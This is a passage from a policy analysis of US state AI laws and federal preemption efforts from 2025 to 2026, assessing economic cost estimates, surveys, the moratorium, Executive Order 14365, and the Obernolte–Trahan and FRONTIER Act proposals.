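
That description is doubtful. A 1% rise in production costs means 1% of everything an industry spends, including wages and rent, while the law covered only AI systems that help make important decisions about people. The institute also modelled a narrower cost, extra spending on human-resources technology across most industries. Assuming this spending rose by 10%, it estimated a cost of $99.4 million a year and a loss of 1,480 jobs in 2030. The 10% is also a guess, but the result shows how strongly the estimate depends on the choice of input.

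A separate estimate of about 30,000 lost jobs covers AI developers and the wider technology sector. The institute began with a 2018 study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, who found that venture investment in the EU fell after the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, took effect. The institute assumed that Colorado's law would reduce the growth of venture investment by 17%, which in its model led to 328 fewer jobs in 2030. When it used the study's larger figure, a 39.6% drop in the amount raised per deal, the loss was 764 jobs.

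It then cut the technology sector's contribution to economic growth by about 40%, which raised the estimated loss to 30,359 jobs and $5.5 billion in GDP. This step accounts for nearly all of the estimate, and the evidence doesn't justify it. Much of the sector doesn't depend on venture capital, so a fall in venture funding is no reason to expect an equal fall in the sector's growth.

*Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), a Colorado Sun opinion article that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce promoted in June 2026, repeats the estimate even though the law is gone. The article also cites a report by the chamber's foundation as indicating that the law's passage helped cause a "tech-exodus". The law never took effect, so any companies that left because of it must have done so in anticipation. Some may have, but researchers would need to compare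 Colorado with similar states over the same period to establish that the law was responsible.

Crenshaw and Richards used REMI to extend the Colorado analysis to the whole country. They estimated that requirements like Colorado's could slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17% and eliminate 92,000 jobs. Their larger estimate, a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030, depends on a 1% fall in productivity, which they say the Common Sense Institute "projects" for Colorado.

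The Common Sense Institute took the 1% from a James Madison Institute study of Florida, which presents it as an assumption about the effect of "regulatory red tape", and calculated what the same assumption would mean for Colorado. It also notes that forecasters such as the IMF and Goldman Sachs expect AI to raise productivity by between 0.1% and 1.5%. A 1% loss would therefore cancel two-thirds of the gain even on the most optimistic forecast. That seems far too much for a law that, by the Common Sense Institute's account, leaves most work tasks unaffected.

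Even with better inputs, these models would not measure the cost of a patchwork of state laws, because the national estimates apply Colorado's requirements to the entire country, which would make the rules uniform. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, does not isolate that cost either. It estimates how much preemption would save the federal government, and attributes the saving both to consistent rules and to the removal of burdensome ones.

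### Surveys and bill counts

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has also surveyed small businesses. Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% are concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. One-third said they would scale down their use of AI if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. In June 2025 the Chamber published a letter supporting the moratorium that cited a finding that 25% of small-business owners were already avoiding AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns.

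These answers are good evidence that owners are worried, and that worry can do harm if it puts them off useful software. But the owners were predicting how they would react to rules that most of them had never had to follow, and California's would have applied to few of them. The survey doesn't measure what any law costs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Defining the future of business* therefore overstates the evidence when it describes a Chamber report as "proving" that a patchwork of state laws would harm 77% of small businesses already using AI.

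Bill counts are another common measure of the patchwork, but they exaggerate it. Fortune's commentary reports that states introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted at least 145, or about one in eight. Legislators had introduced over 800 more by March 2026, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Some of the broadest bills failed. Engine reports that Connecticut's SB 2, for example, passed the state senate in 2025 but went no further.

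Many bills would place no duty on a company even if they passed. Langehennig and Roney (2026) sorted state AI bills by purpose in *Regulate, Promote, or Study*, using a language model whose output people then checked. They classed 61.7% as regulatory, while one in four only set up task forces, studies or reports. Counts of enacted laws can mislead in the same way, since the 276 enacted bills in the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* include state budgets that pay for AI research.

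A startup needs to know how many laws in force apply to its product, and that number will be very different for a therapy chatbot and a stock-control tool. Bills that fail still create work, because somebody has to follow them in case they pass, but trade associations can do much of that work for many firms at once.

### Research on startups

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether state AI laws reduce the number of startups in a state, their funding or the products they offer. Recent research has examined the effects of the technology, not the laws. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that startup formation was 20% higher in industries more exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones, and that the growth reached regions with little venture capital. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found that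 startups more exposed to generative AI became more productive and moved through funding rounds faster after the release of ChatGPT.

These results make it hard to argue that state laws have halted AI entrepreneurship, but more startups might have formed without the laws.

The effect of the laws would be difficult to measure, partly because few broad ones have been in force for long. Comparing the number of startups in each state would also miss much of the effect, because a company in Texas may have to obey Colorado's law if it sells there. Researchers could instead check whether companies withdrew products from a state when a law took effect, or whether small developers' legal bills rose with each additional state that regulated their product.

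The nearest substitute is research on the GDPR. According to the Common Sense Institute, a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman found that, compared with the United States, monthly venture deals in the EU fell by 17% to 26% and the amount raised per deal fell by roughly 34% to 40%. The institute also describes a study that found that developers withdrew mobile apps and that launches of new ones fell by half shortly after the law took effect.

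Unlike the job forecasts, these studies measured what happened after a law took effect, and they are good evidence that regulation can hurt young companies. They are weaker evidence about the effects of state AI laws, most of which are much narrower than the GDPR. They also provide little evidence about the harm from a patchwork of state laws, because the GDPR replaced differing national laws with a single regulation for the EU.

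## Why did states and safety groups object, and how have later proposals responded?

Unlike the GDPR, the moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without setting common rules to replace them, and opponents in both parties objected to this.

### No federal standard

In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general complained to Congress that the House bill proposed nothing to replace the state laws it would block. On 3 June, 260 state legislators also sent a letter objecting to the bill's preemption of state AI laws. They came from all 50 states and included 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Half of the signatories were therefore objecting to part of their own party's bill.

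Many opponents would have accepted some preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told MacKenzie that there was "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework. He objected that the moratorium had "nothing to offer when it comes to federal governance".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a similar position in The New York Times on 5 June. He sympathised with the worry about inconsistent state laws but called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He wanted a federal law that would make developers of the most powerful models publish how they test for serious risks and reduce them. He accepted that such a law could then override state laws. Anthropic would have had to obey it, but this would have taken little extra work because the company already published such documents.

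Supporters replied that a pause would give Congress time to write a national standard. But the House text did not require Congress to write one, and the ban would have run for ten years either way. A pause might have slowed Congress down, because companies that face no state rules have less reason to accept federal ones. Seventeen months after the Senate vote, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. A moratorium might have changed that, but if it hadn't, the states would have spent those months unable to enforce most of their AI laws.

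In *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, O'Donoghue (2025) was not persuaded by the supporters' precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, because that act dealt with one narrow question of taxation, whereas the moratorium covered a whole industry. He considered even the tobacco industry more modest, because when it asked Congress to preempt state rules on smoking in 1965, it recognised that it would have to accept some federal legislation, in the form of warning labels.

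O'Donoghue agreed that differing state laws raise costs for startups, and cited the different disclosure rules in Colorado and Utah. But she knew of no clear case where a company could not comply with two states' AI laws at once.

### The ten-year term

Opponents also thought ten years was far too long for a technology that changes every few months. Amodei expected AI to change the world fundamentally within two years, and wrote that "in 10 years, all bets are off". O'Donoghue argued that states can respond to new problems faster than the federal government can.

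Congress could have ended the moratorium early, as supporters could point out, but that would have been harder than enacting it. An ordinary repeal bill, unlike the budget bill, would have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

Cruz's deal with Blackburn partly met this objection by cutting the term to five years. But the history of the Internet Tax Freedom Act suggests that Congress may extend a short moratorium. That law's ban originally lasted three years, and Congress renewed it repeatedly before making it permanent in 2016.

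### Children, deepfakes and consumers

On 19 May 2025, more than 100 civil-society groups, including unions, civil-rights organisations and consumer advocates, signed a letter to the House opposing the moratorium (National Consumer Law Center, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). They listed harms that had already occurred: chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, biased healthcare decisions, and fabricated sexual images of women and girls. They called the moratorium a "total immunity provision" and said it would leave a company unaccountable even if it deliberately built a harmful algorithm.

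That was an exaggeration. As the moratorium's supporters pointed out, general laws on fraud, discrimination and negligence would still have applied to AI, and the House had exempted criminal penalties. But this reply doesn't address the groups' better argument, that general laws would become nearly impossible to enforce if states could not make companies disclose how their systems work. For example, an applicant unlawfully rejected by a hiring program can sue for discrimination, but may never learn that a program was involved. The moratorium would have left the discrimination law in force but blocked a state law requiring the employer to disclose its use of AI.

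O'Donoghue added examples from both Democratic and Republican states. The moratorium could have blocked New York's law against "addictive" social media feeds for children, because of how the law defines an algorithmic feed. The moratorium would probably also have ended a Wisconsin law that requires political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content. Even a Utah law that mostly promotes AI was at risk, because it also requires some disclosures and creates civil liability.

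Blackburn gave related reasons for abandoning the deal, warning that technology companies could continue exploiting children, artists and conservatives. Like Carson and Amodei, she did not oppose preemption in principle, but she wanted federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act to come first.

Other opponents were less flexible. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), the civil-society coalition told the Senate on 25 June that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable" and called the condition on broadband money "budgetary blackmail".

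### Severe risks

Both coalition letters also warned of larger dangers, such as AI systems that help people attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons. Supporters had a stronger reply here, because a dangerous model can do harm in every state, wherever its developer is based, which makes the federal government the natural regulator.

Some defenders of state power agree that Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, took this position before a December 2026 panel, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He wanted states to keep their authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. But Congress had not acted, so he proposed a state bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

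The House text would have blocked that kind of interim measure. California, New York and Illinois adopted frontier AI laws after the Senate vote, and a moratorium would have stopped them from enforcing the main duties. Those laws also gave Congress a model. The federal bills of 2026 use the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations or impose similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. This is some evidence for the old argument that states are useful places to try out policy.

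### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 House Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. This would have avoided the Byrd rule, but the bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate. Trump called for a single federal standard and promised it would protect children. The attempt failed in early December, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would look for another route.

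Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed agencies to identify "burdensome" state laws and withhold some federal funds, including broadband money, from states that kept them. Michael Moore, a Democratic state senator in Massachusetts, considered the order "constitutionally questionable", and legal challenges were under way by June 2026, according to his office's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

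An executive order cannot repeal or suspend a state law. Only the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised can override one. The task force can sue, but a judge has to agree that the state law is unlawful. Agencies can attach conditions to grants only where Congress allows it. Trump's signing of the order therefore did not change the legal duties of companies in states with AI laws.

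The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, goes slightly further, contending that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). This is right about presidents but too broad about agencies, whose rules can preempt state law if Congress has given them the power.

Federal pressure can still change what states do. Colorado replaced its AI law after the Justice Department backed xAI's lawsuit challenging it. Fiefia's bill died in the Utah Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and planned to bring the bill back.

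The order did little to meet the objections of 2025. It created no duties for developers in place of the state laws it targeted, and it had no end date. It called for White House advisers to draft a federal law but barred them from proposing to preempt state protections for children. This exception was a concession on scope, but only Congress could give it legal effect.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

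Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill before finding Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. LawAI reports that she attributed her decision to the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

Their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, appeared on 4 June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as California's law, would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

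The draft therefore addressed much of the 2025 criticism. It contained a federal standard for frontier safety, it was much shorter, and it spared most laws on particular uses of AI. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, DLA Piper expected laws on companion chatbots to survive, for example. But Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping a role in enforcement.

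Carson, who had been open to targeted preemption a year earlier, called this a "generational mistake", objecting that it turned the states' minimum protections into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

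On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to reject the preemption clause. ARI helped to organise the group. According to the office of State Sen. Michael Moore, the legislators feared the clause would threaten state measures on training models with copyrighted works or child abuse material, on building systems that discriminate, and on consumer privacy. They also predicted that technology companies would use the clause in court against laws it was never meant to cover.

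That prediction was reasonable, because a model's development is hard to separate from its use. Tennessee's felony law on emotional-support chatbots, for example, is meant to protect their users, but it regulates training, so a company could plausibly have called it a law on development.

The draft also fit the small-developer argument poorly. It would have overridden the frontier laws, which already spare most small developers, and left in place the hiring and chatbot laws that burden startups. California's training-data law is an exception because it applies to developers of any size.

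### From the July bill to December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, outside audits and checks, and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws, laws protecting minors, rules on the use and deployment of AI, and rules on what states themselves buy and use.

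The heavier duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) apply to "large" frontier developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over the previous three years. Regulators could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The sponsors again appealed to the interests of startups. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that the bill would let "smaller innovators" build technology instead of dealing with red tape, in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's own duties would leave smaller developers free to do this, but the state laws it would displace give most startups the same freedom.

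The House referred the bill to committee on the day it was introduced, and it was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

By then, safety groups wanted more than a narrower clause. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies called for binding federal standards that states could exceed. They cited incidents involving AI agents that summer and urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". How strong a federal standard should be is also disputed. After a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its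 ‘safety first’ approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three leading frontier AI bills as of early December, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. They are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

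Yet on 1 December Fiefia criticised a three-year preemption provision in what Keith calls the "Frontier AI Act". "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The different versions of the legislation explain most of the conflict:

| Proposal | Federal duties on developers | State laws it would override | Duration of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | None | Most AI laws | Ten years |
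| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Yes | Laws on developing AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes | Frontier laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date in Trahan's summary |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Yes | No stronger state laws | Not applicable |

The three-year limit comes from the June draft, which became the basis for the FRONTIER Act. Fiefia's criticism applies to that draft, and his wider objection to preemption also applies to the July bill, but neither applies to Trahan's revised version. Obernolte, the main Republican advocate of preemption, was not formally a sponsor of that version, though Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan were still talking. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Democratic-controlled Congress.

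The trade association CCIA still wants one set of rules for the whole country. On the same panel as Fiefia, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent requirements cost smaller businesses the most and could drive some services out of certain states. He gave the example of laws that require a company to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data it can use to do so. Schruers said the aim was a harmonised national approach and that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective".

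Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, replied that Congress could achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections. Courts would then resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal law as usual. This might work for frontier safety, where state laws are already similar. It would be less helpful to a startup with a therapy chatbot, because the three leading bills cover frontier models and would leave states' differing chatbot rules in place.
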